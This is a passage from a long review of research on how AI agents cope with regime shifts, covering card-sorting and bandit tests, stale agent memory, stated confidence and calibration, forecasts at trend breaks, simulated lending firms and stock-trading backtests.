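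A lender's agent trained in a simulator might therefore learn to cut back in a kind of recession it had never practised, but only if it first sees cutting back succeed somewhere. If 1% of 1,000 practice scenarios contain a recession and the agent sees each scenario once, at most ten groups can reward it for cutting back in time. Whether ten would be enough is unknown, because the threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe. Lower learning rates required two to three times as many successful groups. Across twelve changes of recipe, with models of 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or puzzles.

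### Sorting cards with existing models

The researchers also ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After a single failure, the final version of the model switched 95% of the time when its preference for the familiar tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. An agent that treated changes as rare would have tried the same tool again, so this model may have switched too soon.

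Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure how well people adapt when a rule changes. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which attribute counts, and learns only whether each match was correct. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. Continuing to apply the old rule is called a perseverative error.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and 120 people on a 64-round version, with a new rule after every eight correct answers in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. Li and colleagues report that all the models except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, although the difference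 was negligible for GPT-4o. People made fewer perseverative errors than other errors.

A high share of perseverative errors may mean only that a player makes few careless errors, not that it is stubborn. Even a perfect player would make mostly perseverative errors. Suppose that colour, shape and number always point to different cards. The perfect player makes one perseverative error after each rule change, because it can't detect the change until it gets an answer wrong. It then has two rules left to choose from and picks the wrong one half the time. Over 64 rounds, it would make about six perseverative errors and four others.

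The instructions also helped by telling every player that the rule would change periodically and that errors were a signal to adjust, whereas an agent in a market gets no such warning.

A model can also notice a change without adjusting its stake. In another task, Li and colleagues showed the same five models ten boxes in two colours and asked them to bet on the colour of the one hiding a coin. The mix varied from 6:4 to 9:1. The models almost always chose the likelier colour, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% of their points whatever the mix. Under the Kelly rule, the stake would be 20% for a 6:4 mix and 80% for a 9:1 mix. However, the models were told to win as many points as possible, and the largest allowed bet maximises the expected number of points, so these two may have been following the instructions.

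Results on card sorting have varied with the models and the setup. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model it tested was well below human accuracy, and that perseverative errors did not fall as a model gained experience with the new rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models did better on card sorting than on the other two tests, and several scored in the range of the 11 people who took it. The weaker models had trouble when the cards were shown as images. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had excluded.

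### Choosing between options that pay by chance

In card sorting, the feedback is always accurate. In a bandit task, the feedback also depends on luck. The player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. In a restless bandit, those probabilities change over time.

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models on a two-armed restless bandit in which the better arm sometimes became the worse one. Most of the models were small, and several were "System One" decision models, which return a choice in a single step without writing out any reasoning. Three of these adapted. Jev chose the newly better arm 37% of the time in the first five trials after a reversal and 85% of the time in trials 15 to 19. Intern-Decision went from 42% to 91%, and Nox from 55% to 83%. Four others, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B, chose the better arm between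 43% and 55% of the time in the later trials, which is about chance.

Another model, Minitaur, chose the same arm in all 800 trials. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on records of human choices in psychology experiments. The results did affect the probability it gave to the arm it chose, which ranged from 56% to 93%, but never enough to change its choice.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found something similar in Centaur, another model trained on human choices. One arm gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. In some of 32 runs, Centaur kept choosing the original arm to the end. Its training data had included a task with several reversals, so a lack of examples does not explain the failure. Compounding imitation errors might explain it, since few people would repeat one choice 50 times.

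Larger models can also be rigid when they have to answer immediately. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, limited GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model to a single token (a word or part of a word) per choice, with 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. The payoffs never changed. When both options paid 25% of the time and the models ran at the setting with the least randomness, they chose the same option in at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs. This didn't reduce their expected payoff, because the options were equally good.

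When one arm paid 75% of the time and the other 25%, sticking with one arm worked well. At the same setting, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 won 73 and 74 times per 100 trials, close to the 75 expected from a player who knew which arm was better. But the models rarely checked the other arm. DeepSeek switched after 2% of its losses and GPT-4.1 after 10%. If the arms then swapped payout rates and the models kept switching at these rates, their usual arm would lose 75% of the time. DeepSeek would take about 67 trials on average to try the other arm once, and GPT-4.1 about 13. Wang and colleagues left changing payoffs to future work, and a long run of losses might well make the models switch sooner.

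More randomness was a poor remedy because it made Gemini-2.5 switch more often without improving its judgment of when to switch. At the highest setting, the model switched after about half of its losses, and its winnings fell to 50 per 100 trials.

Reasoning before answering may help. In Hou's comparison on 74 card-sorting decisions, Claude models that reasoned first got 64% to 66% right, while the small open models got 19% to 43%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the Claude models are also far larger and the two groups answered in different ways. Having Llama 3.1 8B write out its thoughts lowered its accuracy on the full card-sorting task from 31% to 26%, partly because about a sixth of its answers were invalid.

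### Memory that describes the old regime

In most of these tasks, the agent sees a short history in its original order. An agent that has worked for months has too much history to show in full, so a program has to choose which parts the model sees. Run and Ding describe several ways in which the history, or the choice of what to keep, can lead an agent to keep acting as if a past regime still applied.

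The model may imitate trajectories in its context that earned high returns before the change, because they look like excellent examples to follow. Training rarely teaches a model to discount outdated trajectories, because a typical training example describes one consistent task from start to finish. Run and Ding recommend mixing evidence from before and after a change in the same training example, and rewarding the model only if it acts on the evidence that still applies.

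A long history can also outweigh new evidence simply because there is more of it, as with the lender that needed 22 months to recognise a crisis. Researchers can test for this by lengthening the old history while keeping the new evidence the same. If the agent then switches later, the old history is delaying the switch.

Retrieval can bring back outdated cases. A search for similar situations doesn't account for whether the world has changed since, and a search for high returns favours cases that succeeded before the change. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The memory held both the old and the new version of each fact. For queries about the current version, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated one first 53% of the time.

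Moving the most recent of the top results to first place cut that figure to 5%, but the old versions stayed in the text that the model read. This made the answers worse for one of the two models that Murshed tested as readers. In another comparison, two memory systems returned the same first statement for every question but different text after it. When the text showed no dates, the readers' accuracy differed between the systems by 30 points for one model and 66 for the other. Overwriting the old version solves this, but the program must first detect that two notes concern the same fact. Exact name matching did this almost perfectly until later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The share of searches that put the current version first then fell from 97% to 17%.

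New information can make an agent's stored note wrong without mentioning the note's subject. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates something an agent has stored about a user. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it, and they had trouble recognizing that a change in one part of a person's life affected memories about another. Similarly, a lender's agent would need to infer from a factory closure that its notes about nearby restaurants may be out of date.

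A summary that preserves the average result may leave out the few recent cases that broke the pattern, and with them all evidence of the change. Run and Ding consider summaries in ordinary language especially risky because such summaries turn many observations into advice that still sounds authoritative after it has become wrong.

Suppose a lender's agent has notes on 200 restaurant loans. Of these, 190 date from a boom, when 95% of restaurants repaid, and ten date from a recession that has just begun, when only 60% repay. A $1,000 loan earns $100 if the restaurant repays and loses $500 if it doesn't, so lending is profitable only if more than 83% repay. For each new applicant, the agent retrieves the ten most similar notes, and similarity doesn't depend on date. On average, 9.5 of the ten come from the boom, and there is a 59% chance that none comes from the recession. The agent will expect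 about 93% of applicants to repay, for a profit of about $60 a loan. But because only 60% will repay, it will lose an average of $140 a loan.

With 50 notes, the estimate is still about 93%, but its standard error falls from roughly 8 percentage points to under 4. A summary saying that about 93% of restaurants repay would be true of the whole record but would omit that four of the last ten defaulted.

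If the agent used only its ten latest notes, it would see the defaults and stop lending to restaurants, but it might keep refusing them after the recession ended. Run and Ding call this over-forgetting, in which an agent recovers slowly because it has discarded evidence that applies again. They recommend testing every memory system on one case where the agent should drop old evidence and another where it should use old evidence again.

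### How far puzzles resemble real work

A single failure is much stronger evidence of a rule change in these tasks than in most real ones. In card sorting, one wrong answer after a run of right ones proves that the rule has changed. In the key puzzle, each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. For a trader watching for a small fall in the average return, as in the earlier example, a 1% loss multiplies the odds by only about 1.16, which is why detection takes months. Sorting cards well shows that a model acts on clear proof. Weighing hundreds of weak hints is a different skill, which these scores barely measure.

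Changes are also much more frequent in the laboratory than in practice. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the rule could change about six times in 64 rounds, while a lender may go ten years without a recession. Another problem is that card sorting is a decades-old test, so a large model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. Li and colleagues reworded their tasks for this reason, but rewording may not disguise a well-known puzzle.

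Causes are easier to identify in small artificial worlds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could change how often a corpus showed the right switch, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the training hundreds of times. Nobody can do that with the pre-training of a large commercial model. The team also could not test their count on OLMo-3-7B, because it won only 60% of the normal games and did not play well enough for reinforcement learning.

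It is unclear how this result would apply to large models. The internet text used to train them includes many accounts of people who changed course in time, so they may already try the right response often enough for further training to strengthen it. But if the simulator used for that further training contains mostly good years, it may weaken the response instead.

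## Measurements of how confident agents say they are

In the key and card puzzles, researchers inferred a model's beliefs from the tool or card it chose, but they can also ask a model for a probability. Three studies from 2026 measured the confidence of agents that write code, search for facts or use other tools. None changed the conditions partway through, so applying their results to regime shifts is an inference. Forecasts of epidemics and prices give more direct evidence about shifts, but they come from models that make a single forecast and take no action.

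### Agents that estimate their own success

An agent that has just written a program is usually too sure that it works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Three-quarters through | After the work | After a search for bugs |
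|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates also barely distinguished solved tasks from failed ones. For a random pair of one solved and one failed task, the GPT agent gave the solved task the higher estimate 58% of the time after reading the finished work and 62% of the time before any work existed. Guessing would achieve 50%. The other two models also did slightly better before the work than after it, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

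Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes a reviewing agent more confident. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the task depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it couldn't look up. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

Confidence fell as the work went on, but by about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. By the three-quarter mark, Claude's estimates were too low.

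Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad solutions, so they were no more informative. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad solutions, although this could be chance. Lowering estimates can improve calibration without helping anyone decide which solutions to check. For example, an agent that gave the same 35% estimate for every GPT task would be perfectly calibrated.

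### Search results and error messages

Tools can change how confident an agent is in its mistakes. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a tool, and with a tool after reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not honest confidence. They averaged its stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

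On one set of factual questions, this confidence rose from 88% when the model answered from memory to 90% with search and 95% after training. On competition mathematics, it fell from 97% without tools to 92% when the model could run Python code and 87% after training. In a version with 72 billion parameters, tested without the extra training, confidence changed in the same directions but by less.

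Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat any related text as support for its answer.

These averages cover only wrong answers. Search and training also raised accuracy on the factual questions from 16% to 43%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy across all questions probably shrank. Running code corrected only a small part of the overconfidence in mathematics, since the model was still 87% confident in its wrong answers.

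Code execution may do little to protect a lender's agent in a recession, because a program that averages five years of boom-time repayments will run without error even though the data are out of date. Search could help if it finds early reports of rising defaults, but it could also make the agent more confident in an outdated view if it finds last year's forecasts.

### Warning signs across a whole run

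An agent's run contains evidence of trouble besides its stated confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low or unstable probabilities can be a sign of uncertainty. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turned these probabilities into 48 features. Some describe how the probabilities change from step to step, and others how much they vary within a step. A third group covers the first and last steps, which are often the most informative, and the rest cover properties such as the number and length of the steps.

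The predictor multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of success:

C = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of features, and the weights w and the constant b come from past runs with known outcomes. One version sets many of the weights to zero. With only 100 to 400 past runs to learn from, this simple formula did better than neural networks.

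Zhang and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping runs with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and success rate across the groups. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the agent's stated confidence had an error of 0.656, or about 66 percentage points, compared with 0.031 for the predictor. The next table shows how well predictors worked on tasks they were not trained on.

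| Learned from | Tested on | Calibration error | Error if it learns from the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA (factual questions with several steps) | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| Seven sets of questions | GAIA (assistant tasks that need tools) | 0.118 | 0.142 |

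The third row shows the worst failure, yet that predictor ranked runs by their chance of success as well as one trained on the exam itself. It probably expected far too many successes because it was trained on much easier questions. A regime shift could cause the same problem. A predictor trained on an agent's decisions in a boom might still identify the agent's riskiest decisions in a recession, while greatly underestimating the chance of failure for every decision.

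The method works only where the model's provider reveals token probabilities. In *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, Mao (2026) also objects that such predictors treat every step alike, whether the agent is choosing a tool or interpreting the tool's output. Mao proposes separating these kinds of step but has not yet tested the idea on agents.

### Ranges for future numbers

A lender needs a forecast range to judge how low its cash might fall. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage, and requested ranges that would contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The models could search earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%.

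Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and access to search improved coverage, especially for the weaker models. Models did worst when the answer was a large number. Most covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

Asking a model for a range that is more likely to contain the answer may not produce one. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% coverage, and 64% when they asked for 99%. Averaged over several small models, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. If such a model forecast a lender's cash with the same error rate, about a third of the outcomes would fall outside a range that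 should miss only one in 100.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models base their ranges on only part of their probability distribution, leaving out the tails. If that part holds 65% of the probability, no range drawn from it can cover much more than 65% of outcomes, whatever confidence level the user requests. Ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities support this explanation. They covered 90% of answers at the 99% level, so the token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than the model's stated ranges did.

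Models are better calibrated on some yes-or-no questions. On 1,367 real events settled by October 2025, every model selected for *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had better calibration than the market baseline. Models can also be underconfident. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident about events they thought likely, but when the prompt asked for a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

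### Forecasts when growth breaks

The closest evidence on regime shifts comes from series that grow faster and faster and then turn. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured the rank correlation between how well they forecast and their scores on an index of general ability. The correlation would be +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

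In simulated epidemics, the models saw 60 days of rising cases before a public-health measure cut transmission. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When growth was linear before the fall, the correlation was +0.61, so a fall alone did not put the more capable models at a disadvantage. They were better at recognising exponential growth and projected it further.

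The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases, American house prices after 2005 and prices during hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these three because their trends had broken, so they are poor evidence of how often models fail. A fairer test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine, regardless of how each season went. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

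Measles cases sixteen weeks ahead should have fallen below the models' stated 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average they did so only 21% of the time, so the forecasts were usually too low. More capable models gave wider ranges and came closer to 90%, but they still scored worse because the score also depends on how far off each forecast is. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 points for each case the forecast is too low and 0.1 points for each case it is too high. A forecast that is 1,000 cases too low gets a penalty of 900 points, and one that is a million too high gets 100,000, so a few very large overestimates can outweigh being closer to 90% overall.

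Whether these forecasts would harm an agent's owner depends on the decision they are used for. A hospital that plans for too few patients runs out of beds, but it would probably dismiss a forecast that was a million patients too high as absurd.

Knowledge of past breaks did not reliably help. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, though models may just have recalled the pandemic. Naming them made no difference for hyperinflation, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but then followed the trend and gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

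Forecasts can also be too cautious once a break appears in the data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a Google time-series model, not a language model, on simulated series with a structural break. Its 80% ranges covered 83% to 89% of outcomes. The 80% ranges from standard statistical methods covered 97% or more, because the break made the data look more variable, which widened the ranges to about twice the width of TimesFM-3's.

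### How an average hides the shifted tenth

Suppose a lender's agent forecasts cash each month and adds a margin of $1.93 million on either side. In nine months out of ten, its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 million. In the tenth, after a shift, the standard deviation is $3 million. The range covers 94.6% of outcomes in normal months and 48% in shifted ones. The average is

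0.9 × 94.6% + 0.1 × 48% = 90%,

so the agent appears to have perfect 90% ranges. To have 90% coverage in both conditions, it would need a margin of $1.64 million in normal months and $4.93 million in shifted ones.

If the lender holds just enough in reserve to cover the bottom of the range, it runs short in 2.7% of normal months and 26% of shifted ones. The shortages are also larger in shifted months, which make up a tenth of all months but account for about 84% of the money the lender can expect to be short.

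A routine correction can produce this pattern. Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to its target by widening every range by an amount calculated from other questions with known answers. Their guarantee holds if new cases resemble the old ones, and even then it applies only to the average. (Later trials tested ranges that adapt after each error.)

*Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses a measure that would expose the problem. It calculates coverage over short periods, squares each period's distance from the target, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the lender, this gives about 14 percentage points if each period falls within a single regime. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) describes a check that compares how often extremes occur with how often the forecasts predicted them. Both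 methods need enough shifted or extreme cases, so neither works on a record that covers only calm years.

### What training does to confidence

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning normally gives no reward for admitting doubt. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets more reward on average than no answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that the training therefore encourages guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training made Qwen3-8B more accurate at mathematics and more confident, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

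*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a remedy that scores the stated confidence as well as the answer. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

R = c − λ(q − c)²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, so honesty pays.

However, the penalty also reduces the incentive to attempt hard questions. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − λp(1 − p), which for λ = 1 is only p². An answer with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.04, barely more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues found that search agents trained with this reward often lost accuracy. They proposed another reward that is between 1 and 1.5 for a right answer and between 0 and −0.5 for a wrong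 one, depending on confidence. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B on the factual questions.

| Reward | Expected reward for an honest 20% chance | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.20 | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Full penalty (λ = 1) | 0.04 | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| One-third penalty (λ = 1/3) | 0.15 | 44.5% | 0.307 |
| Separate scales for right and wrong answers | 0.22 | 45.5% | 0.303 |

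The reward that produced the best calibration also halved accuracy. The last two rewards preserved accuracy but left the model far too confident. A logarithmic penalty, another common way to score probabilities, would be worse for accuracy than any of these. If it were added to the correctness reward, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would receive a higher reward on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

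Developers can also choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes rewards that favour one or the other, and training with them tended to produce the matching bias. Since a gambler loses more by overestimating the odds than by underestimating them, the developer of a trading agent might prefer rewards that favour underconfidence.

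These rewards teach a model how often it is right under the conditions of its training. An agent trained to give honest probabilities in a simulated boom, where 95% of borrowers repay, could still give that figure after a recession began. Other training may make this problem worse. Merrill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In simulated epidemics, that training made forecast errors at least ten times larger on 41% of series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the other steps in that training.

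### Whether confidence predicts commitment

Stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence, and later either committed to an answer or abstained. Among models that did not reason at length first, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. Confidence calculated from token probabilities showed no such difference. A rule that lets an agent act only when it states 90% confidence or more may therefore mostly allow actions the agent would have taken anyway.

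Okcu and colleagues found that the typical agent in their grid worlds had settled on its action about halfway through its reasoning. The chance that its preferred action would change at the next check fell from 13% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 2% in the last tenth. So a probability that an agent states at the end may describe a decision it has already made.

Much less is known about how agents choose the size of a commitment, such as a bet or a loan. In the coin-betting task described earlier, two models staked about the same share of their points whatever the odds, although their instructions may explain this. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* treats choosing the size of a bet as a separate skill from forecasting and leaves testing it to future work. A lender could test its own agent by recording each forecast beside the amount the agent lends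 and checking whether it lends less when its forecasts get worse.

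## Simulated downturns and replays of past crashes

An agent risks nothing by making a forecast, so researchers who want to see what resources it commits when conditions worsen have to give it something to manage. Some have built simulated firms that can go bankrupt, and others have run backtests that cover crashes such as those of 2008 and 2020.

### A lender with eleven years to survive

Han and colleagues released their simulated lending firm, EnterpriseArena, in March 2026. A model runs the firm's finances for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the model can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the bank balance or running a cash forecast. It then takes one of three actions: closing the books to get accurate accounts, asking for outside money, or passing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

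A successful request for outside money brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, after a delay of one to six months. The agent has to ask by month 27 to be sure that money from a successful request arrives by month 33. Each successful sale of shares cuts the next one's chance of success by a quarter.

Only 16% of the models' runs lasted all 132 months, and five of the eleven models had no run that lasted that long. The table shows some of the results.

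| Who ran the firm | Runs that survived | Average length of a run | Months with no action | Average peak cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | 131 months | 2% | $181 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 months | 58% | $100 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 months | 83% | $54 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 months | 82% | $78 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 months | 95% | $52 million |
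| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 months | 99% | $39 million |

Most models had five runs, so a 20% survival rate means that one run survived. Gemini's average and spread are consistent with only two runs, one of which survived. There are too few runs to rank the models closely, but Qwen3.5-9B did strikingly better than a model from the same family with more than 40 times as many parameters.

The two professionals built up more than $150 million in cash within the first 20 months, long before they needed it. They asked for money less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but raised about $69 million per successful request, compared with about $24 million for the model. The averages and spreads imply that the two financed their reserves differently, with one borrowing about $150 million and the other nothing.

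The scoring penalized firms unusually little for holding a large reserve. A surviving firm's score is five times its latest annual revenue, plus its cash, minus $5,000 for every enquiry, with no deduction for the share of the firm that new investors now own. GPT-5.4 declined to sell shares partly because doing so would dilute the existing owners. A real finance chief would have to weigh that dilution, but it doesn't affect the simulator's score.

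Han and colleagues place most failures between months 40 and 60, when outside conditions turned from favourable to adverse. The failures may fall into two clusters that the averages don't show. *Procedural Graphs* (2026), a later study that uses the same simulator, puts crises at months 32, 59 and 112. GPT-5.4's five runs averaged 43 months with a standard deviation of 14, which is what three runs ending at month 33 and two at month 59 would produce.

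Every run follows the same economic path, based on historical data from January 2015 to December 2025 with the dates disguised. Only the firm's own results vary at random. Five runs therefore test a model on the same downturns five times and provide little evidence of how it would handle different ones.

### A firm that nobody was watching

GPT-5.4 passed in 99.1% of months. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it first read the accounts and found that growth in lending had used up $52.1 million in a year, while operations had brought in only $170,000. It concluded that survival depended on slower growth or new capital. It then ran a cash forecast with the tool's default lending rate of 6%, although it had just looked up market rates of 0.55% and 1.5%. The forecast showed cash doubling within a year, and the model abandoned its earlier conclusion.

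It took no action for the rest of the run. Cash sank to $1.9 million in month 34, recovered to about $15 million by month 52, and then fell again. In month 58 the firm had $0.55 million left, but the model described its cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's balance. The firm went bankrupt a month later.

The model was overconfident in calling the firm healthy without checking, but its main problem was that it relied on an outdated balance. A more cautious forecast based on that balance would still have started $5.75 million too high, and a single enquiry would have corrected the figure.

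Qwen3.5-397B made many enquiries and still failed. In months 1 to 17 of one run, it ran 25 cash forecasts, many of them to compare growth rates, but never opened the firm's accounts. It later adopted a plan for 3% growth and kept to it while the loan book shrank. It first requested funding in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the firm ran out of cash. Every forecast started from the model's own assumptions, so running more forecasts could not show that those assumptions were wrong.

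Newer models have also run out of money in simulations. In *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), agents ran an online shop for a simulated year, and ten of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17, before the first sales revenue had arrived. Across all runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of them, the shop's payment wallet held enough to cover the shortfall, but the agent had not moved the money. Cash ran short mainly because revenue took weeks to arrive, so the benchmark tested routine cash management more than responses to a regime shift. Large cash buffers helped shops survive but limited their growth.

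### Single stocks in good and bad years

A backtest runs an agent on real past prices instead of an invented firm. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the FINSABER framework, which covers American stocks from 2004 to 2024, and used it to test two published agent designs, FinMem and FinAgent, with GPT-4o-mini. Each agent traded one stock at a time and could buy, hold or sell, but could not bet on its price falling. The stock lists included companies that later left the market.

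The study compares strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which measures reward for each unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − interest rate) / volatility,

with all three expressed per year. A stock that returns 11% with a volatility of 20%, when interest is 3%, has a ratio of 0.4. A negative ratio means that the investor would have done better to leave the money in the bank.

| Strategy | Ratio in bull years | Ratio in bear years |
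|---|---|---|
| Holding the stock | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. Simpler methods did better. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, had a positive ratio in both rising and falling years.

The bear-year result probably depends on 2008 alone. A year counts as a bear year if the S&P 500 index of large American companies loses at least 20%. The index came close in 2022, but a fund that tracks it lost 18.6% including dividends, so 2008 is the only clear case. The bear-market examples that Li and colleagues plot also all come from the 2008 crisis.

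The Sharpe ratio is also a poor guide to how much risk an agent took. Suppose a stock loses 25% in a year with a volatility of 40%. With interest at 3%, holding it gives a ratio of −28/40, or −0.70. An investor who keeps half the money in an account earning that interest loses only 11% but has the same ratio, because the volatility and the shortfall against the interest rate both halve.

Extreme caution can even produce a worse Sharpe ratio. In FINSABER's return formula, an agent earns nothing on days when it holds no stock, but the ratio still subtracts 3% interest. An agent that held the falling stock on one day in 100 would lose only about 0.25%, with volatility of about 4%. Its ratio would be −3.25/4, or −0.81. The effect appears in one of the rule-based strategies, which gained 2.5% a year on randomly chosen stocks with an average drawdown under 9%, but had an average ratio of −0.39.

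FinMem probably wasn't that cautious. On the same random stocks, its volatility over the whole period was about three-quarters that of simply holding them, so it must have held them much of the time. In 2008, its drawdown on shares of the tractor maker Deere came close to 75%, compared with about 50% for the index. The plot does not show the drawdown for an investor who simply held Deere.

FinAgent's configuration named an "aggressive trader" as the preferred style, so some of its risk-taking may also have come from its instructions.

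### Selling in the crash and returning late

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured exposure directly. Its benchmark, rta-bench-1, dates from November 2026 and replays the American market in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. After every fifth trading day, an agent chooses up to ten of 56 large stocks to hold, and the rest of its money earns interest. Six models completed 91 runs. All were small or mid-sized, so the results do not cover the strongest models available at the time.

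The next table gives average returns from runs in which the agents could not see company names or dates.

| Strategy | 2020 | 2022 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | +7.2% |
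| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Agents' average share in stocks | 49% | 44% | 57% |

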